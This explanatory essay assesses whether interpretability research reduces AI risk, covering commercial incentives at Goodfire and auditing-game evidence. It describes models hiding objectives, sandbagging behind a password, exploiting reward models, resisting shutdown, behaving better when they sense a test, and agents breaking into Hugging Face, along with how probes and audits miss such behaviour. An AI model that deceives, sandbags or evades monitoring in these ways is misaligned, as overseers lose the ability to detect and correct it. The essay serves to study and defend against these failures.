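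One commenter on Nanda's post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with any deception it contained. Nanda thought this might help if anyone could do it, but he worried that the understood part could still carry hidden information, or that pieces that make sense separately could combine into something harmful. Another commenter estimated that the best explanations so far accounted for 20% to 50% of the tiny parts of models they covered.

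Nanda is less sure what happens if AI systems automate interpretability research. He says he can't predict what thousands of years' worth of such work would produce, and he thinks that much could plausibly be done before superintelligence arrives.

### Guarantees and lower risk

*Provably safe systems* (2023) calls for mathematical proof of safety, arguing that without it, malicious AI systems will very likely find the weaknesses. It expresses hope that automated theorem proving and mechanistic interpretability will make such proofs routine. But a proof would need a precise statement of what the system must never do, and the recipe-book example suggests how hard that is to write for a system acting in the world.

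Nanda doesn't expect any method to provide a guarantee. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that it would be like guaranteeing that a particular person will never betray you. He still wants interpretability as one safeguard among several. For instance, probes that use little compute could trigger a slower check that uses more. He used to think the field had a low chance of an enormous benefit, and now thinks it has a high chance of a medium one.

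How much an interpretability tool adds to behavioural tests depends on how many dangerous models it catches that the tests miss. Suppose the tests catch 80 of 100 dangerous models and the tool catches 30%. If the tool is equally likely to catch models that the tests miss, it will catch about 6 of the remaining 20, and 14 will get through. If it catches only models that the tests also catch, all 20 will get through. A weak tool can therefore be worth more than a strong one that misses the same models as the tests. A model that can recognise tests might also be able to hide from probes, in which case both methods would miss it.

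The arguments about enumeration, complexity and proving absence count against a guarantee, but they give little reason to think that those 6 extra models would go undetected. To show that interpretability doesn't reduce risk, a sceptic has to argue that other methods would catch them anyway, that catching them wouldn't help, or that having the tool makes people more reckless.

### Whether other methods would do as well

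Segerie argues that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. His main alternative in 2023 was to read the model's chain of thought. He expected that the first AI capable of planning a catastrophe would have to write out much of its reasoning, and he put the chance that such reasoning would stay readable at about 60%. Fabien Roger, who had set out the hypothesis, put it at 20%. Segerie wanted developers to keep the reasoning readable by preventing models from inventing private codes. He also predicted that if Google DeepMind announced finding deception in a model, it would probably have found it mainly through ordinary prompting.

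Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher who thinks people should treat AI as a normal technology, reaches a similar view from different premises. He told VentureBeat in 2025 that interpretability is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for safe behaviour. Many effective safeguards, such as filters on a model's responses, don't require anyone to look inside the model. People judge most technologies by whether they work reliably in real conditions, and Kapoor calls it a fallacy to think that people must fully understand a system before they can use or regulate it. He also distinguishes a model's capability from its power, which depends on the access people give it.

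Experience supports much of this. Google DeepMind explained Gemini's resistance to shutdown by reading its reasoning. Potts gives another example, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which became extremely sycophantic in 2025. People noticed the problem in its behaviour, traced the causes informally, and fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, no study of the model's internals helped. Potts said in August 2025 that he still had no safety success story. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely in the near term on large teams trying to make it misbehave.

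But nearly every safety measure, including seat belts, is "neither necessary nor sufficient." Kapoor's filters work when the harm is visible in the response, so they could miss flaws like those in the sleeper agent's code. Judging a technology by its performance works well when the technology can't detect whether it is being tested. Limiting a model's access reduces its power, but the AI systems in the incidents Lindsey describes already had enough access to attack real targets.

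Segerie's bet on written reasoning also looks weaker than it did in 2023. In a case Wiblin summarises, models answered yes when asked whether magnesium's atomic number is bigger than aluminium's and yes to the reverse question, and their written reasoning didn't reflect how they had reached the answers. OpenAI's o3 sometimes wrote its reasoning in shorthand. Reading every chain of thought with a second language model may cost around a hundred times as much as running a probe. Potts would invest in interpretability for the long term because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise.

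Another objection is that finding a dangerous model may not help. Segerie quotes a dilemma from Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher. If an audit finds that a model is fine, the model would have been fine without the audit. If it finds that the model is deadly, the developer holds it back and somebody else releases a similar one. This is a serious problem when several companies have similarly capable models and only one is careful. It is less serious if the careful company is well ahead, can use the finding to fix its model, or can convince its rivals. To fix the model, the company has to understand what went wrong, since retraining in much the same way would probably produce a similar fault.

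Segerie's argument that too many people work on interpretability has held up better. In June 2023, 14 of 16 final projects at ARENA, a training programme for AI safety researchers, were about interpretability. Nanda agreed in 2025 that mechanistic interpretability was probably too popular compared with other safety research. That is a reason for some people to work on something else, but the tools could still be useful.

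### What has changed since 2023

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie has since reviewed his own post. He is still glad he wrote it but says some of its claims are now incorrect. He has become more optimistic about the field, mainly because of SAEs and representation engineering. His optimism about SAEs may have been premature, since Google DeepMind later found them disappointing.

Other claims are now out of date. Segerie reported no publicly known use of an interpretability technique in a leading deployed model, but developers now increasingly monitor deployed models with probes. He also wrote that interpretability had taught people nothing about deception. Since then, auditors using SAEs have found a goal that colleagues had hidden in a model, and steering has exposed misaligned behaviour that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not show in ordinary tests. The Sonnet result also partly provides the success story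 that Potts found missing.

He was also sceptical that people could learn anything new from a model's internals, and cited a study of the chess program AlphaZero that had found only concepts people already knew. Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues later extracted new concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters, including former world champions. Nanda says this took a lot of work and is the only example of its kind he knows of.

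Segerie's argument against enumerative safety has held up much better. Google DeepMind's team has given up on completely reverse-engineering models, and Nanda's reasons for doubting that interpretability can guarantee safety overlap heavily with Segerie's.

### False confidence

Segerie's political objection is that partial understanding could make things worse, because people easily mistake a little insight for control. He also suspects that some safety research mainly helps make the large AI companies' work look legitimate. Above all, he objects that interpretability supports the idea that people must build dangerous AI and then align it, when they could decide not to build it.

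Nanda's favourite example of misplaced confidence is a well-known paper on editing facts. Researchers changed a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the model then gave train directions to Rome when asked how to get there. Later work suggested that the edit, which had seemed to replace the old fact, had only drowned it out with a much louder signal. If a user mentioned loving the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model could answer "Rome". A developer who made the same mistake with knowledge of biological weapons might release a model believing the knowledge was gone, when a user with full access to the model could recover it fairly easily.

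Confidence in an interpretability tool could cancel its benefit. In the earlier example, the tool reduced the number of dangerous models getting through from 20 to 14 in every 100. If the company responds by putting 43% more equally risky models through the same process, about 20 get through again, and any further increase makes the total risk higher than it was without the tool. For a weaker tool that stops only 5% of the dangerous models that would otherwise get through, an increase of about 5% is enough to cancel the benefit.

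In the comments on Segerie's post, a critic named Richard rejects arguments of this form. He accepts that useful work can sometimes encourage others to do bad things, but thinks avoiding the work for that reason is usually a mistake. He also thinks safety by design requires understanding what happens inside networks. Segerie answers that somebody still has to weigh the harm against the good. Another reply to these arguments is that careful interpretability can reduce false confidence. Researchers can measure what their tools miss, as they have begun to do with SAEs, and people deciding whether to release a model can take those limits into account.

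The size of the effect is unknown, and Segerie doesn't name a dangerous release that an interpretability result made possible. The incentive is easier to document. Amodei writes that companies keep AI out of many high-stakes financial and safety-critical uses because nobody can fully set limits on its behaviour, and he presents better interpretability as a way to change that. Wider use is a benefit if the limits are real, but if customers only believe they are, the research has removed a reason for caution.

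## What customers and investors pay for, and how it shapes the research

Some people think companies' spending on commercial assurance also pays for tools that will help prevent a catastrophe. Others think it distorts the research and gives researchers reasons to keep quiet about what they find. Goodfire is a good case for comparing the two views because it calls safety fundamental to its mission and depends on money from investors and customers.

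### Why companies want explanations and audits

The law requires some companies to explain their decisions. In the United States, a lender that refuses someone credit has to give specific reasons, and Amodei used mortgages in his 2025 essay as an example of a field where the law keeps unexplainable AI out. He wrote that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, especially in industries that value explanations, and that competitors who disliked this should invest in interpretability too.

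Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act similarly gives people a right to an explanation when a company relies on a high-risk AI system, such as one that scores creditworthiness, for a decision that seriously harms their interests. The company must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the companies using them to interpret the output. The Act's main duties for these systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

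Neither article requires anyone to examine a model's internals. Suppose a model refuses a loan to an applicant who earns €30,000 a year and owes €12,000. The lender can run the application again with a debt of €6,000. If the model now approves it, the debt was a main reason for the refusal. This black-box method works less well for a language model that reads a long file, because the file contains too many details to vary. The model's written explanation may also differ from what led to its decision. The law therefore creates some demand for interpretability, though probably less than Amodei's remark suggests.

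The Act's separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models deal more directly with catastrophic risk. Since August 2025, developers have had to test these models, including by deliberately trying to make them fail, and to reduce "systemic risks". The code of practice for these rules lists loss of control and help with biological weapons among those risks. But the Act doesn't specify whether the tests must use a model's internals.

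Companies have also promised governments audits that no statute requires. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In the Fortune essay *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) says the accord has a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the auditors. Avani Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance of the kind she discusses, so she has a commercial interest in the answer.

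In January, Apollo Research (2026), which tests whether models scheme against their developers, left its nonprofit sponsor and became a company, citing quickly growing demand for its research and evaluations. It set up a separate team to build safety products, starting with monitoring for AI agents, and added governance rules meant to protect its mission.

Insurers want better evidence because they set premiums by estimating how often an AI system will lead to a claim and how much each claim will cost, and a new model has little history to go on. If an insurer can rely on a monitor to cut expected claims from $2 million a year to $1 million, it can lower the premium by up to $1 million, which gives the customer a reason to buy the monitor. But a policy pays out only up to a limit. A disaster a thousand times larger than the limit costs the insurer no more than one that just reaches it, so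 premiums give customers little reason to prevent the worst outcomes.

### Goodfire's money and customers

Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded Goodfire in 2024. Goodfire says that Ho and Balsam came from a recruiting startup and that McGrath had founded DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. Goodfire's stated mission is to understand superintelligent AI deeply and design it thoughtfully.

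Goodfire raised $207 million in three rounds over about two years. The first brought in $7 million in 2024. In April 2025 Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, led a $50 million round that Anthropic joined, according to Goodfire's *announcing our 50m series a*. Goodfire raised another $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, and SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) lists Salesforce and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt among the investors.

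Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance a stated public benefit against shareholders' financial interests. Directors may give up some profit for that benefit, but the status doesn't specify an amount. In Delaware, where most venture-funded American startups incorporate, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are also public benefit corporations, so the status is little help in predicting how a company will behave when safety and revenue conflict.

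Goodfire has also published more specific safety commitments. Before releasing Ember, its platform for inspecting and steering models, it removed features connected with dangerous or explicit content and added filters for user inputs and model outputs. Safety researchers could apply to study the removed features, and the company promised regular safety audits. These measures mainly make it harder for customers to misuse Ember. They don't commit Goodfire to spending anything on catastrophic risk or to publishing what it finds inside a customer's model.

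Much of the work Goodfire advertises is scientific research rather than assurance or the prevention of catastrophe. Its partners include the Mayo Clinic, the Arc Institute, which builds models of DNA, and Prima Mente, whose model reads epigenetic data (chemical marks that affect which genes are active). A model like Prima Mente's can learn to recognise Alzheimer's disease from patterns that no scientist has described. Goodfire examined the model's internals and identified a new class of biomarkers, or measurable signs of the disease. SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026), whose headline misstates the size of the funding round, repeats the company's claim that this was the first major finding in natural science to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model that people adapt to many tasks).

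Other customers want models that work better. Glein, Tu and Sirenko, who invested in Goodfire for DFJ Growth, mention efficient tuning of models for financial services and say the company is building a "control layer" for AI. Menlo's Deedy Das says Goodfire helps businesses understand, guide and control their AI systems. AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools* adds robotics and computer vision to the uses, and mentions Silico, an AI agent that runs interpretability experiments for customers.

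These investors mostly describe control over products, which is closer to commercial assurance than to preventing a catastrophe. Their descriptions are some evidence of what they expect customers to buy, but weaker evidence of what the researchers want to do. Investors may also leave catastrophe out of a pitch simply because it doesn't sell.

### How commerce could support safety

Interpretability on large models is expensive because researchers have to run the model, collect its activations and store them. Few university groups can afford to do this with frontier models. Less than three weeks after the $150 million round, Goodfire published a guide to collecting activations from a model with a trillion parameters. Tools that have worked only on small models give little protection against large ones, so finding hidden aims in frontier models requires this kind of engineering, whoever pays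 for it.

Customers also give researchers feedback that the search for deception lacks, because some of their problems have checkable answers. For example, researchers can test whether a proposed sign of Alzheimer's disease predicts the disease in new patients, and so find out whether their method discovered something real. What they learn this way applies only partly to the search for deception, since a model of DNA has no reason to hide anything from them.

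Amodei's remark about commercial advantage relies on competition. If explanations win customers for Anthropic, rivals have to build similar tools, which gives more developers some way to examine a dangerous model. But a method for explaining credit decisions to applicants might not help developers detect a model's hidden goal.

The best evidence that commerce and safety can support each other comes from OpenAI's troubles in 2026. In July its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California later sued the company, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported in November that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders spoke several times with Goodfire while staff were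 investigating how the security breaches had happened.

In this case, the demand for interpretability came from a developer that had lost control of its own systems, which is close to the failure that people worried about catastrophe fear. The same demand would be much weaker without the lawsuits and publicity, and it came only after the damage.

### How commerce could bend the research

Customers pay to avoid harm to themselves. In a hypothetical example, a company loses $10 million a year to complaints and lawsuits over its AI system. A tool that halves the loss is worth up to $5 million a year to the company. A second tool lowers the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one in 100,000, which saves society $10 million a year on average. But a company worth $10 billion can't lose more than that, so the second tool is worth only $100,000 a year to it. The company will pay far more for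 the first tool, even though the second does twice as much good.

A law requiring companies to use the second tool could close the gap. So could buyers who care about the public, including governments, charities, or a developer whose leaders personally fear a catastrophe. Stricter liability wouldn't close it, because a court can't collect more than the company has.

Investors add pressure to find customers. They valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion in February, which is a bet on later revenue. If a company is worth ten times its yearly revenue, to use a round figure, Goodfire would need $125 million a year to justify that valuation, and $500 million a year to justify one of $5 billion. Charities are unlikely to spend that much on one company's search for hidden aims in AI models, so most of the money would have to come from businesses that want better products or from AI developers.

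Goodfire also competes for the few experienced people in the field. Glein and colleagues call it the centre of gravity for interpretability, and name Cammarata, McGrath and Lee Sharkey, the first author of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, among the researchers it has attracted. The effect on safety depends on what these researchers would otherwise be doing. Sharkey was at Apollo Research, which works directly on scheming. Hiring someone who would otherwise have improved a large company's chatbot is a smaller loss to safety, or perhaps a gain.

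Commerce could also affect what the company publishes. A firm that sells interpretability benefits when people believe that networks are readable, as Cammarata argued they are in October 2026. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, Altman took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during the talks with Goodfire. Some support for the research came from outside the company, although Shone and Dunlap did their study for a programme run by Anthropic, which owns a stake in Goodfire. The commercial interest is a good reason for people with no stake to repeat the measurements, though it is not evidence that the research is wrong. They can do so because much of the work uses open models.

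The essay is also some evidence against the idea that customers decide what gets researched. Whether single neurons have single meanings is a basic science question, and it had no obvious buyer when Cammarata started working on it. Venture capital can pay for research like this because investors don't expect an immediate return, but commercial pressure will probably grow as they get closer to wanting their money back.

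### What Goodfire's chief scientist said in February 2026

On the day Goodfire announced its $150 million funding round, McGrath published an essay on "intentional design", which means using interpretability to guide what a model learns during training. In an online discussion that month, a critic wrote that a lab's whole offering was now to measure misalignment and then train against the measurement, and expected this to make interpretability harder overall.

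McGrath agreed with another commenter that such training was one of several directions at Goodfire and not crucial to its profits. The critic wasn't convinced, because the company's marketing made the idea central, and people who had worked with Goodfire or knew it well had said it mattered a great deal to sales. McGrath also wrote that he would endorse the technique for a frontier training run only if researchers had a strong check that it had not spoiled the measurement.

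He then committed Goodfire to not working on self-improving superintelligence, and said he was surprised that he needed to. The critic welcomed this but asked how it fitted with serving the leading AI companies, which seemed likely to the critic to be among Goodfire's main customers. By the critic's account, all of those companies had said they aimed to build self-improving superintelligence within two or three years.

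McGrath thought it highly unlikely, for commercial reasons. There are so few leading developers that any one of them could demand exclusive rights, so a deal would have to be enormous to be worthwhile. At that price, a developer would have a strong incentive to build the technology itself, which would be easy because the work is close to what it already does. Goodfire would also struggle to fit its methods into a developer's training system without revealing how they worked.

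The critic replied that a developer usually ends up buying the startup after using its products for a while, and that the purchase removes most of those obstacles. The critic also couldn't see how investors expected to profit except from frontier training, where most of the money seemed to be.

McGrath gave three reasons why Goodfire hadn't promised to refuse the leading companies as customers. Goodfire might want to sell them tools for monitoring models in use, which he considered almost certainly harmless. It might develop techniques that help alignment while making models only slightly more capable. And if it found a training method that met a high standard, the method would be worthless unless developers used it at the critical time. He admitted that he had not worked out how that would happen.

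The discussion also touched on whether outsiders could trust Goodfire's account of itself. The critic said the company had asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, which forbid them to criticise the company, and that some were secret. McGrath didn't dispute this but declined to go into details. He said the default paperwork no longer included such agreements and accepted that people would trust the company less for now.

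Former employees are among the few people who could say whether sales had changed the research, so these agreements matter more than the discussion suggests. Removing them from the default paperwork helps with new staff, but McGrath did not say that Goodfire had released people who had already signed, and he did not rule out using the agreements in particular cases.

### The OpenAI offer and agreement

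Events soon tested McGrath's forecast. During the summer, a senior OpenAI executive proposed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times its February valuation, or making some other commercial arrangement. The two companies didn't reach a deal, because Goodfire's leaders believed that staying independent and selling to several AI developers might be worth more in the long run. The fullest account is IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese news article that summarises The Information's reporting.

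The same article reports that Anthropic invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025, or 2% of that round, and that this was Anthropic's first direct investment in another startup. An investment that small is unlikely to give Anthropic much control over Goodfire. Selling the whole company to OpenAI would have threatened Goodfire's independence far more, and rival developers would probably have lost access to its tools.

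On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced an agreement with Goodfire and three other organisations. Goodfire's researchers will work inside OpenAI, using their own platform to monitor training runs, debug unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. IT之家 describes the focus as "model forensics", in which researchers examine a model's internal computations for known risks and odd behaviour that ordinary monitoring might miss.

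McGrath's forecast has been poor, since one of the leading developers is now using Goodfire's technology in training. He didn't break a promise, because he had refused to rule such companies out, and monitoring was among the exceptions he described. The critic correctly expected an attempt to buy Goodfire but has so far been wrong about the outcome.

McGrath's commitment on self-improving superintelligence is harder to assess. He answered the critic's question by predicting that the leading companies would not be customers, but that answer no longer holds. Goodfire could argue that watching a training run for misbehaviour is different from helping a model improve itself. That distinction becomes hard to maintain if the models Goodfire helps debug go on to do AI research.

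### Access, independence and freedom to publish

OpenAI had promised something broader in September. After Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give them access like an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents all four organisations as independent assessors and sets rules for disclosing conflicts of interest and for cooling-off periods.

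Goodfire's role fits that description least well. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to make improvements, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi writes that this looks a lot like contract work and that he is glad OpenAI is getting the help. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) calls Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four, because nobody has explained what "deep access" means. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but readers can easily check the criticism against the published terms.

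Apollo Research has better protection, at least on paper. Six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, but can't ask them to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) says the staff may also tell the public about the conditions and limits of their work, so readers should be able to tell when something is missing.

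Even so, OpenAI decides which employees Apollo's staff can approach freely. Apollo's staff can publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. Transluce, another of the four, is examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests but can't publish results about internal-only models.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio carried the report as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which also quotes Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired. He argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors get the same access as an employee, "as opposed to being hired to do a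 specific job." OpenAI responded that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Korbak's distinction matters most for Goodfire. An engineer hired to find faults in a training run can lower risk directly, without publishing anything, by reporting them to the people responsible, who then fix them. For a fault to influence a regulator, a rival developer or the public, somebody outside OpenAI has to hear about it, and Goodfire's interests can conflict with those of outsiders. Goodfire has reason to avoid embarrassing a client because it hopes to sell to several developers and OpenAI has already shown that it might buy the company.

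A researcher who refuses such terms keeps her freedom to publish but loses the chance to study the most important models. Goodfire has also worked with open models. Ai2, a nonprofit, releases its models with the data and code used to train them. In September 2026 it described how Goodfire traced unwanted behaviour in a model to individual training examples and tested fixes that kept the model's other improvements. Anyone with enough computing power can check that work. But the models that broke into Hugging Face were not Ai2's, and a method that finds faults in an open model might miss them in a more capable one.

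For catastrophic risk, the access is probably worth having even on poor terms, because unreleased models may already be able to do damage and few outsiders can examine them. The terms should affect how much weight people give the results. If Goodfire finds a problem and OpenAI fixes it, the work is useful whoever paid for it. But if Goodfire reports finding nothing, people outside OpenAI should trust that report about as much as they would the same statement from OpenAI, unless they can see which models Goodfire examined, what its tools would have missed, and what OpenAI asked it to leave out.

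## Whether looking inside models finds misalignment that other methods miss

Whether to trust a clean report from Goodfire, or any other auditor of a model's internals, depends on what its methods would have caught. To find out, researchers have to compare those methods with simply questioning the model and reading its answers and any chain of thought. An interpretability tool is worth having if it finds misalignment that people miss this way, or explains a case they have found but don't understand.

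In a November 2026 review, Barez and colleagues argue that behavioural tests cannot reliably detect a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. But they write that it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are good enough for such failures, and they list when mechanistic understanding is necessary as an open problem for the field.

Some of the evidence comes from auditing games, in which one group hides a fault in a model and another group looks for it. Because the first group knows what the fault is, it can check the other group's findings. Tests and investigations of real models matter more, but researchers can't check those results against a known answer.

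### Anthropic's game with a hidden objective

In early 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit the flaws of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. If a reward model gives higher marks to recipes containing chocolate, for example, the trained model adds chocolate whether or not it suits the dish. The researchers then trained the model not to reveal this objective, and asked four teams who knew nothing about the objective to work out what was wrong with the model.

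The three teams that succeeded had the model's parameters and training data, and between them they used SAEs, manipulative prompts and searches of the data. The fourth team, which could only prompt the model, failed.

Google DeepMind cites the game as a case where SAEs helped to extract a hidden goal. But the winning teams had access to both the model's internals and its training data, while the losing team had only prompts, so the result doesn't show which kind of access mattered. The training data included documents about the model's flaws, so a team could make a lot of progress by searching for the right term, without examining any activations. Only four teams took part, so if access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with only prompts.

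### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Human auditors can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the single model with 56. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and passing off hard-coded answers as solutions to impossible programming problems. They trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, using either sample conversations or invented documents describing the behaviour. They then trained the model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gave four versions of each behaviour.

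The agent could chat with the model in every run, and in all but the baseline runs it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. It ran 16 times on each model with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing the inputs | 58.0% |
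| Sampling the user's next message, with a second model writing the inputs | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with a second model writing the inputs | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from a general-purpose automated audit | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box. In text completion, the agent gives the model raw text without conversation markers and lets the model continue it. The second tool makes the model write the user's part, and the third forces it to begin its answer with particular words. These tools were no improvement over ordinary chat when the agent had to think up the inputs itself, but they helped once a second model supplied varied inputs.

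White-box tools, including SAEs, steering and activation oracles, clearly helped in only one of the four conditions. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. The rate stayed at about 34% on models that had learned from conversations and had the same weaker training. On models with the stronger training, the tools made the agent slightly worse.

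Some of this is due to the auditing agent. On a model that hard-coded its answers, the SAE features pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, a strong clue, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed it. A human specialist might have done better. Steering towards honesty did harm for another reason. The steered models often admitted to misalignment they didn't have, and the agent then investigated the false confessions.

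The design also favoured the black-box tools in one respect. The SAEs and activation oracles used activations from 50 generic prompts, while the best black-box tools generated new inputs to suit the investigation. A model that gives Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise may have nothing unusual in its activations until a user claims to be one of them. No white-box tool helped find this behaviour. Having the model write the user's messages exposed it in 29 of 32 runs on the versions with weaker training, because the model repeatedly invented users who worked at Anthropic.

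The game should also have suited white-box tools because training on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, whereas misalignment that arises by itself may be spread more widely. Sheshadri and colleagues mention earlier work by Minder and colleagues, in which an agent that compared a model's activations before and after such training identified what the training was about significantly more accurately than agents that relied on prompts. A developer can make this comparison because it keeps earlier versions of its models, but an outside auditor would have to ask for them.

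AuditBench gave its agent only one extra tool at a time, so the results don't show how much the methods add to each other, for example how many models an activation oracle would have caught that text completion missed. In the case that Sheshadri and colleagues describe in most detail, a model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when users brought up specific laws. Tools that examine the model's internals identified this more often than chat alone, and so did better questioning. Chat alone succeeded in 1 run of 16, SAEs in 8, activation oracles in 14, and two of the black-box tools in 15 each.

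### Models that underperform on purpose

Black-box methods did much worse against sandbagging, in which a model hides an ability during tests. Sandbagging could lead a developer to release a model that is more dangerous than it appears. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute had a red team prepare five models, two of which sandbagged. A blue team then had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbagging models.

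One of the sandbaggers, which the red team called Cedar, imitated a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Asked how many musical instruments were in a list that included five trombones, Cedar answered 11, which is correct, with the password and 8 without it. The weaker model answered 6. Cedar's mistakes did not reveal that it was sandbagging, because weak models really make mistakes of that kind.

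The blue team relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying out prompts, and was right about one model in five. It wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". It also strongly suspected all three innocent models. One of these was a copy of the model the team was using as a harmless reference, with extra layers added to make it look bigger.

The team had stronger evidence than this from probes it had trained to detect deception. To train them, it instructed each model to play an honest or a dishonest character making statements about the world. Cedar's probe scores were high across many of the tests, and no other model showed such a consistent pattern. The team gave the scores little weight because it couldn't establish that the probes were detecting deception rather than something that happened to accompany it.

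These doubts were reasonable. The red team had guessed that double negatives would set off such probes, so it trained an innocent model to overuse them, and this worked. The probe for Oak, the other sandbagger, gave readings that nobody could interpret. The probes also had an advantage, because the rules barred the red team from training its models against them. The game shows that a model's internals can contain information missing from its transcripts, but that auditors may have no good grounds for acting on it.

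The blue team caught Cedar by retraining it. In a second phase, the team could fine-tune the models, and it trained them on a single correct answer to a test question. Cedar's scores rose so sharply that the team raised its estimate of the probability that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. This method requires access to a model's parameters but no understanding of them, so it isn't interpretability. The team still judged only two of the five models correctly, partly because it ran out of time. Later analysis found that the same training would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points on the one test where it sandbagged.

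Retraining can also produce false alarms. One model that wasn't sandbagging improved by 10 points on a science test, which the blue team mistook for a sign of sandbagging. This may not matter to a developer that mostly wants to know what a model can do, because retraining brought out the full ability of both sandbaggers without anyone having to prove they were hiding it. Taylor and colleagues warn that models with a password may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag for their own reasons. They also decline to estimate how often any method would succeed, because they had only ten models, across a practice game and the final one, and a single blue team.

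### Sparse autoencoders against simpler probes

SAEs were one tool among many in both games. A few years ago they were the field's main hope for finding faults nobody had thought to look for. The clearest evidence against that hope came from Google DeepMind in 2025, when Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether SAEs helped recognise prompts with harmful intent. They trained probes on about 4,000 examples, some disguised with jailbreaks, and tested them on examples from different datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. They also included harmless prompts that contained harmful text, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

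A simple probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit even its training data. With about 20 features, the probe did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations also did worse on unfamiliar prompts, which suggests that the SAE had discarded information about harmful intent.

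SAEs did help the researchers notice that their harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether a prompt ended in brackets. The researchers removed these differences, which may have kept the simple probe from learning them. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports similar benefits from simple methods without SAEs.

This result is much stronger evidence against SAEs than against interpretability in general, because the probe that outperformed them also reads activations. It doesn't show whether a language model that read only the prompts would have done as well.

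Researchers have since narrowed what they use SAEs for. Google DeepMind recommends that researchers who know what they are looking for build a dataset and a simpler tool instead. In AuditBench, SAEs gave little benefit overall. Anthropic still uses them to audit its models, though increasingly alongside tools that describe activations in words.

### Suppressing a model's sense of being tested

The strongest case for examining the internals of a real model comes from the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report Anthropic published with that model in 2025. Google DeepMind's summary reports that misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8%, which is the top of a range.

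Anthropic tested the model on 100 invented scenarios that gave it a reason to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. The model misbehaved in none of them, and in over 80% it wrote that the situation looked like a test. The researchers then picked 14 directions in its activations that might represent the idea that a situation is fake or a test. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content", and four came from pairs of prompts such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They steered the model away from one direction at a time.

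In every case the model voiced its suspicion less often. It misbehaved in 0% to 5% of the scenarios with most of the directions, and in 8% to 9% with the most effective ones. Steering along ten random SAE features produced no misbehaviour, so the misbehaviour wasn't just caused by disturbing the model.

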